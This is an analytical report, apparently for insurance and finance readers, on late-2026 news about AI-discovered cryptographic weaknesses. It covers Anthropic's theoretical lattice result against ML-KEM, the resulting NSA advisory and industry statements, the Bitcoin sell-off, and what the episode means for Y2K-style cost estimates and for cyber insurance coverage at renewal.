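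The Insurance Business article would deserve more leniency if it was written before the papers came out. Anthropic announced them on X at about 6 pm in New York. The article's US edition is timestamped 18:35 on 30 November, labelled as Universal Time, which would be 1.35 pm in New York, almost four and a half hours before the announcement. The words "reportedly" and "is said to" would fit an article based on early reports. Some journalists did have the story before Anthropic's post. A California radio station's copy of Brumfiel (2026), *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, is timestamped nearly three hours before the post.

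But the label is probably wrong. The Australian edition ran Owens's article under the same headline and summary, with a time of 10:35 on 1 December. The two times are exactly 16 hours apart, which is also the time difference between New York and Sydney at that time of year, and the two web pages have consecutive numbers. The most likely explanation, though the page data don't prove it, is that the site records local time and both editions published at the same moment, about half an hour after Anthropic's post.

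Whether or not the labels are correct, Anthropic had already said publicly that it had not broken ML-KEM when Insurance Business told at least some of its readers that it reportedly had. If the labels are correct after all, the Australian edition repeated the headline more than eleven hours after Anthropic announced the papers.

Other outlets handled the same material better. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, published that evening on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, ended the headline with "not a reason to worry" and explained that the attack was faster only in theory. Martin's headline the next day put "encryption-breaking" in quotation marks and denied that the discovery was a threat. Better coverage from specialist security sites is unsurprising, but general news outlets also included the main qualification. Brumfiel's headline for the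 US broadcaster NPR included the word "theoretical", as did ABC News' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026). In Australia, Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026) presented the claim as a question for experts.

Insurance professionals were more likely to see the Insurance Business version. Many readers of a trade site first see an article's headline and a line of summary in a newsletter or search results. A broker who read no further could have told a client that the recommended replacement for RSA no longer worked, and the client might have postponed the upgrade that CIRG was urging companies to continue.

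### What an underwriter could conclude that evening

By the evening of 30 November, an underwriter could read CIRG's statement, a couple of pages long, instead of working through the mathematics. The lattice result gave no reason to expect more claims under policies already in force. It did not let anyone read live or recorded traffic protected by ML-KEM. The recorded traffic most exposed to a future quantum computer was still the traffic that relied on RSA or elliptic curves.

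An applicant that had adopted ML-KEM was therefore still a better risk, other things being equal, than one that had not. An underwriter who read "breaks" and began treating the two alike would have removed a reason for clients to upgrade. Charging more for ML-KEM would have been worse, because it would have rewarded companies for keeping encryption that a much smaller quantum computer could defeat.

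The result weakened a common assumption in the industry's advice earlier in the year, that a company was finished with the quantum problem once it had installed the new encryption. Neither Anthropic nor CIRG was now fully confident in the long-term security of structured lattices. That matters most for information that stays sensitive for decades, since replacing ML-KEM later would not protect traffic that someone had already recorded.

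Insurers that offered affirmative quantum cover had the more immediate task of checking their own wording. A clause as broad as Cowbell's public description might cover a future failure of ML-KEM, while one that mentioned only RSA and elliptic curves probably would not. The paper did not make such a failure likely, but it gave insurers a reason to clarify whether their policies covered one before any claim arose.

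The papers contained no evidence about RSA either way. An underwriter could fairly say that nobody had shown a break of RSA, and that the weekend's claims had no named source who had seen one. But it would have been wrong to treat the publication as the full explanation of the rumours. Two days later, US officials disclosed that AI companies had reported separate discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

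## 2 December: Global Finance compares the problem with Y2K

Two days after the papers came out, the financial press turned to what repairs might cost. Daly (2026) wrote in *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K*, an article for the corporate finance magazine Global Finance, that Anthropic's research raised the prospect of corporate repair projects on a scale not seen since Y2K, the effort in the late 1990s to stop computers from misreading the year 2000. Daly cited Gartner's estimate that Y2K cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide at the time, and put that at roughly $600 billion to $1.1 trillion in today's money.

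Daly described the lattice result fairly. He wrote that it posed no immediate threat to the existing standards, though further mathematical breakthroughs could make later attacks more practical, and he passed on the cryptographers' advice to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. But a reader could easily mistake the trillion-dollar figure for an estimate of what the lattice result will cost companies. Most of the work it covers was already necessary before 30 November, because RSA and elliptic-curve encryption must be replaced anyway.

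### Horvath's warning

Daly interviewed only Mark Horvath, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Gartner. Horvath said AI had found a method that "in theory, could break this cryptography that we're all moving to". This is true only in the weak sense that trying every possible key would also break ML-KEM in theory. Anthropic's attack is no more practical than that at the sizes in use.

Horvath said a successful attack on digital signatures could affect the tokens that keep users logged in, digital certificates, cloud key management, cryptocurrencies and other blockchains, digital wallets, and the checks that confirm a message is genuine. He called the repair "a complete rethink of fundamental aspects of your IT infrastructure".

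He was right about the amount of work. A bank that changes its signature method needs new certificates, and every partner that checks its payment messages has to accept the new signatures. But most of the systems on his list still sign with RSA or elliptic curves, so they need the rethink whether or not anyone improves Anthropic's attack.

Daly called the older danger from quantum computers "an additional challenge", although it is the main reason for the migration. He reported that researchers at the California Institute of Technology had cut the estimated size of a code-breaking quantum computer from millions of qubits to between 10,000 and 20,000. Horvath said such a machine was "just a matter of time", and IBM expects to reach that range as early as 2029 or 2030.

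Horvath compared companies' reactions to the five stages of grief, from denial to acceptance. Only about 15% of the companies working with Gartner had reached some form of acceptance, meaning they took the threat seriously, had set money aside and had begun to migrate. Companies that got past the bargaining stage usually moved quickly. Daly didn't give the number of companies or explain how Gartner counted them, and firms that pay for technology advice may be better prepared than most. The 15% figure can't reflect reactions to the lattice result, since hardly any company funds and begins a migration in two days.

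### Where the cost figures come from

Daly took his cost figures from *Quantum Threat*, which the Citi Institute, the bank's research arm, published in January 2026, more than ten months before the lattice result. The Citi Institute cited a web page of the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History and didn't name Gartner, but other sources support Daly's attribution. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) credits the $600 billion estimate to Gartner, and The Quantum Insider's *Drawing The Lines Between Y2K And Q-Day* dates a Gartner estimate of at least $300 billion to March 1998.

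The Citi Institute's inflation adjustment is slightly inconsistent. It doubled the lower figure, from $300 billion to $600 billion, but multiplied the upper one by only about 1.83, and it gave no method. If it adjusted the two estimates from different years, the upper one should have grown by more because it is older. US consumer prices roughly doubled between early 1998 and the end of 2025, so a consistent range would be about $600 billion to $1.2 trillion. The Quantum Insider's conversion, from $300 billion to $543 billion, looks too low.

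The original numbers were forecasts, and their quality matters more than an error of $100 billion. Washington Technology calculated at the time that the higher forecast, $600 billion, came to roughly $2,000 for every US resident, and told readers that the repairs wouldn't cost that much.

Companies and governments spent more than $250 billion worldwide on Y2K, according to a newspaper figure that Judge Chertoff quoted in *GTE Corporation v. Allendale Mutual Insurance Company* (2004), a US appeals court ruling on Y2K insurance. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a government report by Brown and Campbell (1999), estimated the cost for the United States alone at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. In today's money, $250 billion is a little under $500 billion, less than half the top of Daly's range.

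Individual companies, by contrast, often raised their estimates. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* reports that the telephone company AT&T raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million, and the insurer Aetna from $139 million to $195 million. A bank budgeting for new encryption could learn more from these revisions than from the world total, because they suggest that companies underestimate the cost of such work until they examine their systems.

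The Citi Institute said the cost of the quantum migration would vary widely with the size and complexity of each company's systems, and it gave no total. It said the final cost could be much higher than for Y2K because companies have to replace every piece of the older encryption.

### The estimate for an attack on a bank

The Citi Institute estimated that a single-day quantum attack on one of the five largest US banks could cost the economy $2.0 trillion to $3.3 trillion in indirect losses. In this scenario, the attacker would cut the bank off from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for payments between banks.

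The estimate comes from *Prosperity at Risk*, a 2023 report by Herman and Butler for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank. In their scenario, banks waiting for payments run short of cash and fail to meet their own obligations. The shortage spreads through the financial system and causes a six-month recession. Annual output falls by just over 10% in the baseline case and by 17% in the worst case. By comparison, US output fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

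Losses this large assume that someone has a quantum computer that can break the encryption, uses it to get into Fedwire and stop payments, and does so before the authorities can contain the damage. Herman and Butler calculated the losses in mid-2022 and acknowledged relying on extrapolated data, though they thought the true losses would probably be higher. Past supporters of their quantum programme include companies that sell quantum security products.

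The Citi Institute also simplified the scenario. In Nextgov's *Report Estimates Trillions in Indirect Losses Would Follow Quantum Computer Hack* (2023), Butler said the $2 trillion figure was for a single hypothetical attack, while the $3.3 trillion figure was for a sophisticated, continuing breach of an especially valuable target. The label "single-day" therefore seems to fit only the lower figure.

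The Hudson Institute's *Getting the Big Banks to Confront the Quantum Challenge* gives a range of $730 billion to $1.95 trillion for what appears to be the same kind of attack. That range lies entirely below the other, so neither is a firm basis for planning.

The idea that trouble at one bank would spread has better support. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) modelled a non-quantum cyberattack on any one of the five most active US banks and found that it affected 38% of the payment network on average. This makes the first steps of the Hudson scenario plausible, but it doesn't confirm a loss in the trillions.

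The Hudson figure comes from Herman and Butler's model of an attack on the encryption that banks already used, so it is unrelated to the lattice result. One of their remedies was to move Fedwire to post-quantum cryptography. The figure is also not an estimate of insured losses, which would depend on policy limits and exclusions.

### How far the comparison holds

Programmers in the early decades of computing stored years as two digits because memory was expensive, so 1988 became 88. On 1 January 2000 many programs would have read 00 as 1900. A computer might then have cancelled a valid insurance policy or charged a century of late fees. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained that the practice outlasted its purpose because new programs had to exchange dates with old ones. Companies searched their code, rewrote it and tested it, and the date passed without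 a catastrophe. Chertoff thought the repairs may have been part of the reason.

Bankers had compared the quantum threat with Y2K before Anthropic published anything on lattices. In Risk.net's *Quantum computing*, Peter Bordow of Wells Fargo warned of "a Y2K-level event coming" but said nobody knew the end date. Weldon (2025), in *Full-Scale Quantum Computing May Be Years Away. Risk Mitigation Can’t Wait*, reported the view that the consequences would be far more severe than Y2K's. Daly applied the same comparison to Anthropic's result, which it fits less well than it fits the quantum threat.

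Y2K had a known date, but Q-Day doesn't. The Citi Institute quotes estimates that put the chance of Q-Day by 2034 at 19% to 34%, rising to 60% to 82% by 2044. It also cites a prediction market, Kalshi, that implied about a 40% chance of a "useful" quantum computer by 2030. But Kalshi's definition includes a machine that can simulate certain molecules, so its figure isn't a forecast of Q-Day. Governments have partly made up for the lack of a known date by setting deadlines, such as 2030 and 2031 for US federal agencies. No comparable probability estimates exist for a practical attack on ML-KEM.

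Finishing late also has different consequences. A company that completed its Y2K repairs in December 1999 avoided most of the trouble, but switching to new encryption late leaves already recorded traffic exposed. Suppose an insurer moves to ML-KEM in 2031 and its medical reports stay sensitive for 20 years. The reports it sent in 2030 are safe only if Q-Day comes after 2050.

The Y2K defect also certainly existed, and engineers could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward, repairing what failed and running the test again. Brown and Campbell called it "a technological error that can be tested and corrected". RSA's weakness is nearly as certain, given a large enough quantum computer. ML-KEM has no demonstrated defect at the sizes in use, and no test can prove that nobody will ever find one. A company can check that it has installed ML-KEM correctly, but it can trust the mathematics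 only because cryptographers have so far failed to break it.

Y2K faults were usually noticeable, and they sometimes appeared early, when a program had to process a date in 2000 before that year began. The Senate committee cited a survey of 128 large US companies in which 7% had experienced Y2K problems by December 1997 and 37% by March 1998. Managers learned from those failures that the threat was real and where to look for it. The first quantum attacks may come without such warning, as Buselli of IBM had argued in October. The Citi Institute also thought the real Q-Day might come before the world knew about it.

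### One migration or two

Companies expected Y2K to be over once they had fixed the dates. The lattice result makes it somewhat more likely that they will have to change their encryption twice, first from RSA to ML-KEM and ML-DSA and later to methods based on different mathematics. The Citi Institute had already allowed for this in the last of its five steps for companies, which was to stay able to adopt new standards and replace vulnerable methods.

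The extra cost of a second migration depends mainly on cryptographic agility. As an invented example, suppose a bank spends $100 million on its first migration. A second would cost $60 million if programmers had written ML-KEM directly into the code, or $15 million if they had made the encryption easy to replace. If there is a 10% chance of needing a second migration, its expected cost is $6 million without agility and $1.5 million with it, so agility would be worth up to $4.5 million to the bank for this reason alone. The lattice result raised the chance of a second migration, and therefore the value of agility, but nobody can state by how much.

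| Cost | Was it due before 30 November? | What the lattice result changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding where a company uses public-key encryption | Yes | Nothing |
| Replacing RSA and elliptic curves | Yes | Nothing, if the company keeps to its plan |
| Cryptographic agility | Experts already recommended it | It becomes more valuable |
| Higher security levels or backup methods | Often optional | Larger keys and slower systems become easier to justify |
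| Replacing ML-KEM and ML-DSA later | Only as a possibility | The possibility becomes somewhat greater |

Only the last three rows contain costs attributable to the lattice result, and nobody has published an estimate of them. The Y2K total is a better comparison for the first two rows.

Even there, not all the spending is extra. Brown and Campbell noted that some Y2K money went on new software and equipment that companies would have bought eventually. If a bank replaces an old payment system in 2028 instead of 2032, partly to get new encryption, only part of the price is an extra cost.

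Some systems have limited agility. The Citi Institute pointed out that many internet-connected devices are difficult to update after installation. Blockchains are also hard to change because their users must agree, and Bitcoin changes especially slowly. The Citi Institute reported that leading blockchains were testing both a method that doesn't use lattices and lattice-based signatures, including ML-DSA (listed under its earlier name). The lattice result gives blockchain developers a reason to look more closely at the non-lattice method, since switching signatures twice could be especially difficult for them.

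### Who paid for the Y2K repairs

Some companies tried to recover their Y2K costs from their insurers. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Y2K sue and labour claims* counted nine major US cases. According to FindLaw's *Insurance Coverage For Y2K Costs*, the telephone company GTE sued for up to $400 million in June 1999, and Xerox sued for $183 million soon afterwards.

They relied on the "sue and labour" clause found in many property policies. Under this clause, the insurer repays a policyholder for reasonable spending to prevent an insured loss, such as buying sandbags to protect a warehouse from a rising river. GTE argued that the clause also covered the cost of repairing its software before 2000.

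An appeals court in Washington state had earlier decided a similar dispute involving the Port of Seattle. The Port's policies covered computer viruses, and it argued that the two-digit year was one. In *Port of Seattle v. Lexington Insurance*, Judge Agid (2002) rejected this argument because a virus copies itself into other programs and the date field didn't.

The policies also excluded "inherent vice", a flaw in the insured property that causes the damage. The Port replied that the date change was an external event. Agid cited an earlier case in which porous bricks crumbled after rainwater froze inside them. The frost came from outside, but the real cause was the bricks' own weakness, and the same was true of the software.

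The Port's sue-and-labour claim also failed because its policies covered 1997 and 1998, but the losses it wanted to prevent would have begun in 2000. The insurers would not have been liable for those losses, so they didn't have to pay the cost of preventing them.

Business Insurance's *Court denies coverage in Y2K sue and labor suit* (2002) reported that a lawyer for policyholders thought the ruling could influence other cases if more courts accepted its reasoning on inherent vice and the sue-and-labour clause. A federal court in New Jersey accepted that reasoning the next year in GTE's case, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Dodge $381M Y2K Bullet* (2003). The appeals court upheld the decision in 2004.

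GTE had spent about $350 million. Its policies excluded the cost of correcting a defective design, but GTE argued that two-digit years couldn't be a defect because they had been standard practice in the industry. Chertoff replied that, by this reasoning, a company could charge its insurer for virtually every business upgrade. He also agreed with the Washington court about inherent vice. Since the policies excluded the underlying problem, GTE couldn't use the sue-and-labour clause to recover the cost of preventing it. GTE's planners don't seem to have counted on insurance, since their 1996 report listed several ways to fund the work and didn't mention it.

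Chertoff distinguished the cost of repairing the software from the damage a fault might cause. If a Y2K error disabled a building's fire protection and the building burned down, the policies could pay for the building but not for redesigning the software.

These rulings suggest that companies will have to pay for their own move to post-quantum cryptography. They could argue that RSA was standard practice when they installed it, but the same argument about two-digit years didn't help GTE. Timing also weakens their claims, because a company that replaces RSA in 2027 is protecting itself against a machine that may not exist until long after its one-year policy expires. A claim for replacing ML-KEM as a precaution would be even weaker, since there is no known practical attack on it.

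The cases are an imperfect guide because both concerned property policies and Y2K needed no attacker, whereas RSA fails only if someone builds a quantum computer and uses it. Chertoff noted that a computer virus might raise a different question, and that GTE should have identified any spending aimed specifically at outside threats. A company could therefore argue that a quantum attack is external and that RSA has no inherent vice. It would still face cyber policies that expressly exclude most upgrade costs, as Hiscox's specimen does.

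Insurers could also argue that Y2K losses didn't happen by chance. Cozen O'Connor, a law firm that represented one of GTE's insurers, explains in *Y2K The First Party Property Perspective* that even a broad property policy covers only fortuitous losses, meaning those that happen by chance. Agid described the Port's loss as fortuitous, even though a fault with a known date hardly seems to qualify, and didn't decide whether the Port's prior knowledge ruled out the claim. The defence would probably be weaker against a quantum claim, since experts disagree about when Q-Day will come.

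GTE also alleged that in 1998 and 1999 each of its insurers had asked it to accept a Y2K exclusion. It argued that they wouldn't have asked unless the existing policies covered the repairs. Chertoff doubted that the letters supported this, and he declined to use them anyway because he found the policy wording clear. But he noted that New Jersey courts consider an insurer's conduct when deciding whether wording is ambiguous. So if a cyber policy is unclear about quantum decryption and the insurer asks for a quantum exclusion at renewal, the policyholder could cite that request as evidence that the previous year's policy covered the risk.

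## 2 to 6 December: a separate warning, and the response of exchanges and payment firms

On the day Global Finance published its Y2K comparison, US officials announced that AI companies had made separate findings that affected encryption already in use. They kept the details secret. By Saturday the largest US cryptocurrency exchange had declared an internal emergency and Bitcoin had lost more than a quarter of its value. Hardly any of this was a response to the lattice result, although some news reports treated it as one.

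### The advisory of 2 December

The National Security Agency breaks foreign codes and sets encryption rules for US national security systems, which include the networks that hold classified information. On Wednesday 2 December the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of those systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited the familiar danger from quantum computers and recent discoveries that AI companies had reported to the government. It did not name the companies or the encryption methods affected.

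The NSA asked organisations to list every place they use public-key encryption or digital signatures, then assess the risk and replace the most important items first. It gave priority to firmware, the software built into a device, and to hardware roots of trust, the components a device uses to check that its software is genuine. Both can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so a buyer who chooses badly may have to replace the whole machine. Banks would face the same difficulty with cash machines and card terminals. The NSA also wanted new systems to have spare memory and processing power so that their algorithms could be changed later.

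Part of the urgency came from a deadline 30 days after the advisory appeared. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

A longer guidance document told operators to find and remove several encryption methods. According to Matishak and Martin, these included some that websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies use widely. The guidance does not call any of the methods broken or weakened, though a reader could easily take the list that way, and all of them already lacked approval for national security systems. It also suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move. An agency would be unlikely to recommend a larger RSA key if it knew of a general break in RSA.

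The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the US civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, issued a calmer joint statement saying that the recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption concerned. The NSA had warned of "a significant threat" in its own notice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread. The NSA was also writing for organisations that keep secrets for decades, whereas much of what a retail bank protects loses its value within a few years.

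The NSA's advisory was not written for banks and insurers, but the joint statement listed financial services among the sectors responsible for providing secure services. It promised that the government would substantially increase its work with companies in those sectors, but set no new deadline for them.

Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, and recommended "a measured approach" for most others. He suggested that companies ask their cloud providers about their plans, which is practical advice for a smaller broker or insurer that runs little encryption of its own.

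### Why reporters connected it with the lattice papers

Otto wrote that the NSA's push followed Anthropic's disclosures about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, went further, saying the lattice disclosure "fed into" the advisory. The guess was understandable because Anthropic had sent the government its drafts in November, the papers had come out only two days earlier, and officials would not say what the new discoveries were.

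But the advisory contained good evidence against the connection. It told operators to adopt the government's suite of post-quantum methods, which relies on ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A government alarmed about those two standards would not have told its most sensitive networks to adopt them faster. Matishak and Martin noticed that the guidance left the lattice standards unchanged and that the NSA referred to "companies" in the plural.

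*NSA and Big Tech Sound Alarm Over AI Threat to Encryption* (Satter, 2026) reported that experts also suspected a second, more consequential set of discoveries, because the lattice result had little practical effect and the NSA had referred to systems "currently in use". The NSA's wording is weaker evidence than it seems, since much browser traffic already uses ML-KEM, which is lattice-based. Insurance Journal carried the article on 4 December, four days after the Insurance Business headline about a broken standard, so insurance readers then had an account that separated the two findings.

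### The technology companies' call

Late on Wednesday Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's guidance. In the two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), they urged organisations to move to NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible and said they were working to help. By 4 December Eddy (2026), in *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*, counted nine companies.

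Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was much blunter on X. "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it," he wrote, adding that his company had been briefed and could not yet give all the details. He answered one question with "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his posts and other early reactions.

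This was standard advice about what to replace, but it went further in describing the new discoveries than anything officials had said. It also conflicted with the next day's Financial Times, which, according to Satter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had found the flaws and that these did not affect RSA. That would mean RSA-2048, the version at the centre of the November rumours, was unaffected. Neither company answered Satter's questions about the report. The report remained the best public evidence about RSA, but no official confirmed it.

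The Financial Times report was better news for banks than for cryptocurrency holders. Banks use RSA heavily, including in website certificates. Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves, and the report, as Satter relayed it, did not say those were safe.

Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, called such an NSA warning "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Outside experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

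Soghoian (2026) criticized the secrecy in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, arguing that people were panicking because they lacked solid information, and that carrying out a major upgrade in a panic is expensive. He wanted the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak. The case for secrecy is also strong, since naming a weak algorithm tells attackers where to look while most companies are still using it. But some of the harm from the silence fell on firms that had to decide how much to spend without knowing whether their own systems were affected.

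### Coinbase's "Code Red"

On Thursday morning, 3 December, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, published a memo to staff declaring a "Code Red" to speed up the exchange's post-quantum work. Coinbase holds customers' cryptocurrency and has to guard the private keys that control it. Faisal (2026), in *Coinbase Declares 'Code Red' to Rush Post-Quantum Defences*, reported that the work became the company's top internal priority for the rest of 2026 and its security teams could take engineers from unrelated projects. Coinbase aimed to strengthen the protection of customers' assets by the end of the year, according to CoinLab's *Coinbase declares 'Code Red' to speed up quantum defenses* (2026).

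Armstrong told staff there was "no immediate threat" and that Coinbase and cryptocurrency were safe. He justified the emergency by saying that future discoveries could "shorten the timeline". Coinbase had an interest in reassuring its customers, but its decision to pull engineers off other work suggests that its managers took the risk seriously. The memo sped up an existing plan. Armstrong had said on 29 October, a month before the lattice papers, that Coinbase was preparing its storage systems.

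Coinbase can change how it stores keys, how employees approve withdrawals and how customers' browsers connect to its website, but it cannot on its own change the signatures that the Bitcoin network accepts. At the end of October, Bitcoin's participants had not chosen an upgrade path or a date, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Starts Post-Quantum Custody Work as Bitcoin Awaits an Upgrade Path* (2026), and Armstrong hoped they would agree on proposals over the next couple of quarters. Customers' bitcoin will therefore probably still depend on elliptic curves after the year-end work is finished.

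### The fall in Bitcoin's price

*Coinbase CEO declares Code Red* (Roberts, 2026) reported on Thursday afternoon that Bitcoin had fallen almost 15%, from near $60,000 before the warnings to just under $51,000. The price recovered slightly that afternoon, but by Saturday 5 December it was about $43,300. It rose to nearly $44,700 that day, when Anthropic and OpenAI issued a statement, and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief. Faisal wrote on Sunday that cryptocurrencies together had lost about $200 billion and that Bitcoin had slipped below $42,000. Bitcoin was by then about 30% below its price before the warnings.

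The lattice result does not explain this well. Bitcoin does not use lattices, and the price was still near $60,000 two days after the papers appeared. Roberts pointed instead to the warnings from the government and companies, and to Prince's mention of elliptic curves. The fear also grew on Wednesday, when someone transferred 200 bitcoin, worth more than $10 million, out of four wallets that had been dormant for 17 years. Some people suspected a thief with a new way to break keys, but the coins went to a more modern wallet, which suggested an early owner looking for better security.

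Roberts found no evidence that anyone had broken Bitcoin's encryption. An insurer can use the price to judge how frightened traders were, but only loosely to judge how exposed the coins are. On 3 December, CoinLab showed Bitcoin down 12.8% but ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, down only 6.2%, although Ethereum accounts also rely on elliptic-curve signatures. Traders may have thought Ethereum could change its signatures sooner, or the difference may have had nothing to do with encryption.

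Nobody stole anything in the fall itself. The holders suffered a market loss, which cyber and crime policies do not ordinarily cover.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December

On Saturday Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement identifying the discoveries in the government's announcement of 2 December. Researchers at the two companies, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described these discoveries as "unrelated" to the lattice papers, said they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and saw no immediate threat to the public.

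The weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed", so a company cannot remove them with an ordinary software patch and has to change its cryptographic method. The companies recommended the post-quantum standards because these rest on different mathematical principles. Those standards leave AES in place, which suggests that the problem is in public-key cryptography. But the companies didn't confirm this in their statement or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

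The last omission matters for the timing of claims. Oren Falkowitz, a former NSA employee, told Roberts that it makes no difference whether the danger comes from AI or from quantum computers, because "it's all just math". That is true for a company choosing what to install, since the remedy is the same, but not for an insurer. A weakness that needs a quantum computer can't produce claims until someone builds one, whereas a weakness that an ordinary computer can exploit could produce them as soon as an attacker learns the method and can afford to run it.

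The companies' plans are more informative than their reassurance. Both had expected to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Cloudflare, which had also received a briefing, moved its date from 2029 to 2027. All three companies had inside knowledge, and they evidently did not think the move could wait until the government's 2030 deadline. Their timetable is not a fair standard for everyone, because they are large targets with modern software and can change encryption faster than a bank with 40-year-old payment systems.

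In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption was imminent. Britain's cyber agency confirmed an undisclosed discovery on 3 December and also saw no immediate threat. Independent cryptographers could not check the companies' statement as they had checked the lattice papers, and may not be able to for some time, because the two companies are withholding their methods. Soghoian relayed a Reuters report that the NSA had already halted AI cryptography research at the companies and had proposed rules for any future work.

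### Which finding each reaction answered

| Date | Reaction | Finding it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA advisory and the three agencies' statement | The undisclosed weaknesses, along with the older quantum threat |
| 2 December | The technology companies' call | The undisclosed weaknesses, by endorsing the government's guidance |
| 3 December | NIST's statement | Both: confidence in its standards despite the lattice result, and a faster move to them |
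| 3 December | Coinbase's "Code Red" | The undisclosed weaknesses, and discoveries that might follow |
| 3 December | Financial Times report on RSA | The undisclosed weaknesses |
| 2 to 6 December | Bitcoin's fall | Mainly the undisclosed weaknesses, as far as anyone can tell |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI's statement | The undisclosed weaknesses; it mentions the lattice papers only to separate them |

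A company that confuses the two findings can end up doing the opposite of what officials advised. For example, a payment processor might still agree its secret keys with elliptic curves and plan to adopt ML-KEM in 2029. The lattice result concerns ML-KEM, in theory, and is a reason to make it easy to replace later. The undisclosed weaknesses concern some of the encryption now in use and are a reason to adopt ML-KEM before 2029. A manager who believes the NSA issued its warning because of the lattice papers might decide that ML-KEM is the problem and postpone the project. The processor would then keep using elliptic curves for longer, although nobody outside a small group knows whether those are among the methods affected.

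### Why Bitcoin and a bank are exposed differently

Bitcoin's only proof of ownership is a valid signature, so the network accepts any transfer signed with the private key that controls the coins, no matter who signed it. If someone found a practical way to work out private keys from public ones, they could take coins without breaking into an exchange or stealing anyone's phone. The forged transfer would look the same as a genuine one, and no company could reverse it.

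The coins most at risk would be those whose public keys are already visible, including many from Bitcoin's first years. Several newer kinds of address show only a hash of the key until the owner first spends from them, so moving old coins to such an address gives some protection, though it does not fix the signature method.

A bank has more ways to limit the damage from a forged signature. If a criminal forges a corporate customer's signature on a $2 million payment, the bank may stop the payment because the recipient is new or because the customer's finance department denies sending it. If the money has gone, the bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze it, and can correct the customer's balance in its own records while the two sides argue about who bears the loss. It can also cancel the compromised key. If the signature method itself is weak, a new key of the same kind won't help, but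 the bank can switch methods once its trading partners are ready, without the consent of every other user in the world.

These protections have limits, because criminals move stolen money on quickly and some payments become final within seconds. An attack on settlement between banks, the danger Buselli had described in October, could also do serious damage before anyone reversed a payment. Still, banks can often recover part of what they lose to a forged signature, which Bitcoin holders usually can't do.

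Secrecy, however, is a bigger concern for banks than for Bitcoin. Bitcoin transactions are public, so a thief who records them has nothing to decrypt later. A bank's traffic contains account details, loan applications and correspondence that customers expect to stay private. The undisclosed weaknesses have always existed, so if a bank protected its traffic with one of the affected methods, traffic recorded in 2016 could be as vulnerable as traffic recorded in 2026.

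## 4 December onward: the coverage questions for policy renewals

Insurance Business covered the story again on Friday 4 December, with a more careful headline than its first. Hines (2026), in *AI finds theoretical flaws in the encryption standard*, told brokers to ask the coverage questions around harvest now, decrypt later "at renewal now". The timing was good because many commercial policies renew on 1 January, and a client can negotiate terms more easily before signing than after a theft is discovered.

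On 8 December the same site reported that Peter Zimmerli of the broker Aon was hopeful that the industry would beat Q-Day (Snape, 2026, *Post-quantum push raises accumulation questions for cyber insurers*). It also reported that stolen data posed a long-tail risk, meaning that claims could arrive many years after the insurer sold the policy. The policy wording would determine who pays those claims.

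### Upgrading "again"

In a statement on 2 December, eight technology companies urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM, as soon as possible. Hines's summary nearly reversed this by saying that the companies were urging clients to "upgrade again". Under a headline about flaws in a quantum-safe standard, that phrase suggests that companies that have just moved to ML-KEM must now replace it. Clients already using ML-KEM had nothing new to do, and those still relying on RSA would be making their first post-quantum upgrade.

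Other advice that week was similar. NIST promised "a revised and more aggressive deprecation timeline", its schedule for retiring older methods, as Hinton (2026) reported in *Stolen Encrypted Data Could Be Read Years Later*. Google said that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting some certificate authorities' keys that use the P-256 elliptic curve. Chrome and Mozilla also recommended that website operators turn on a method that pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, according to the newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026) in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*.

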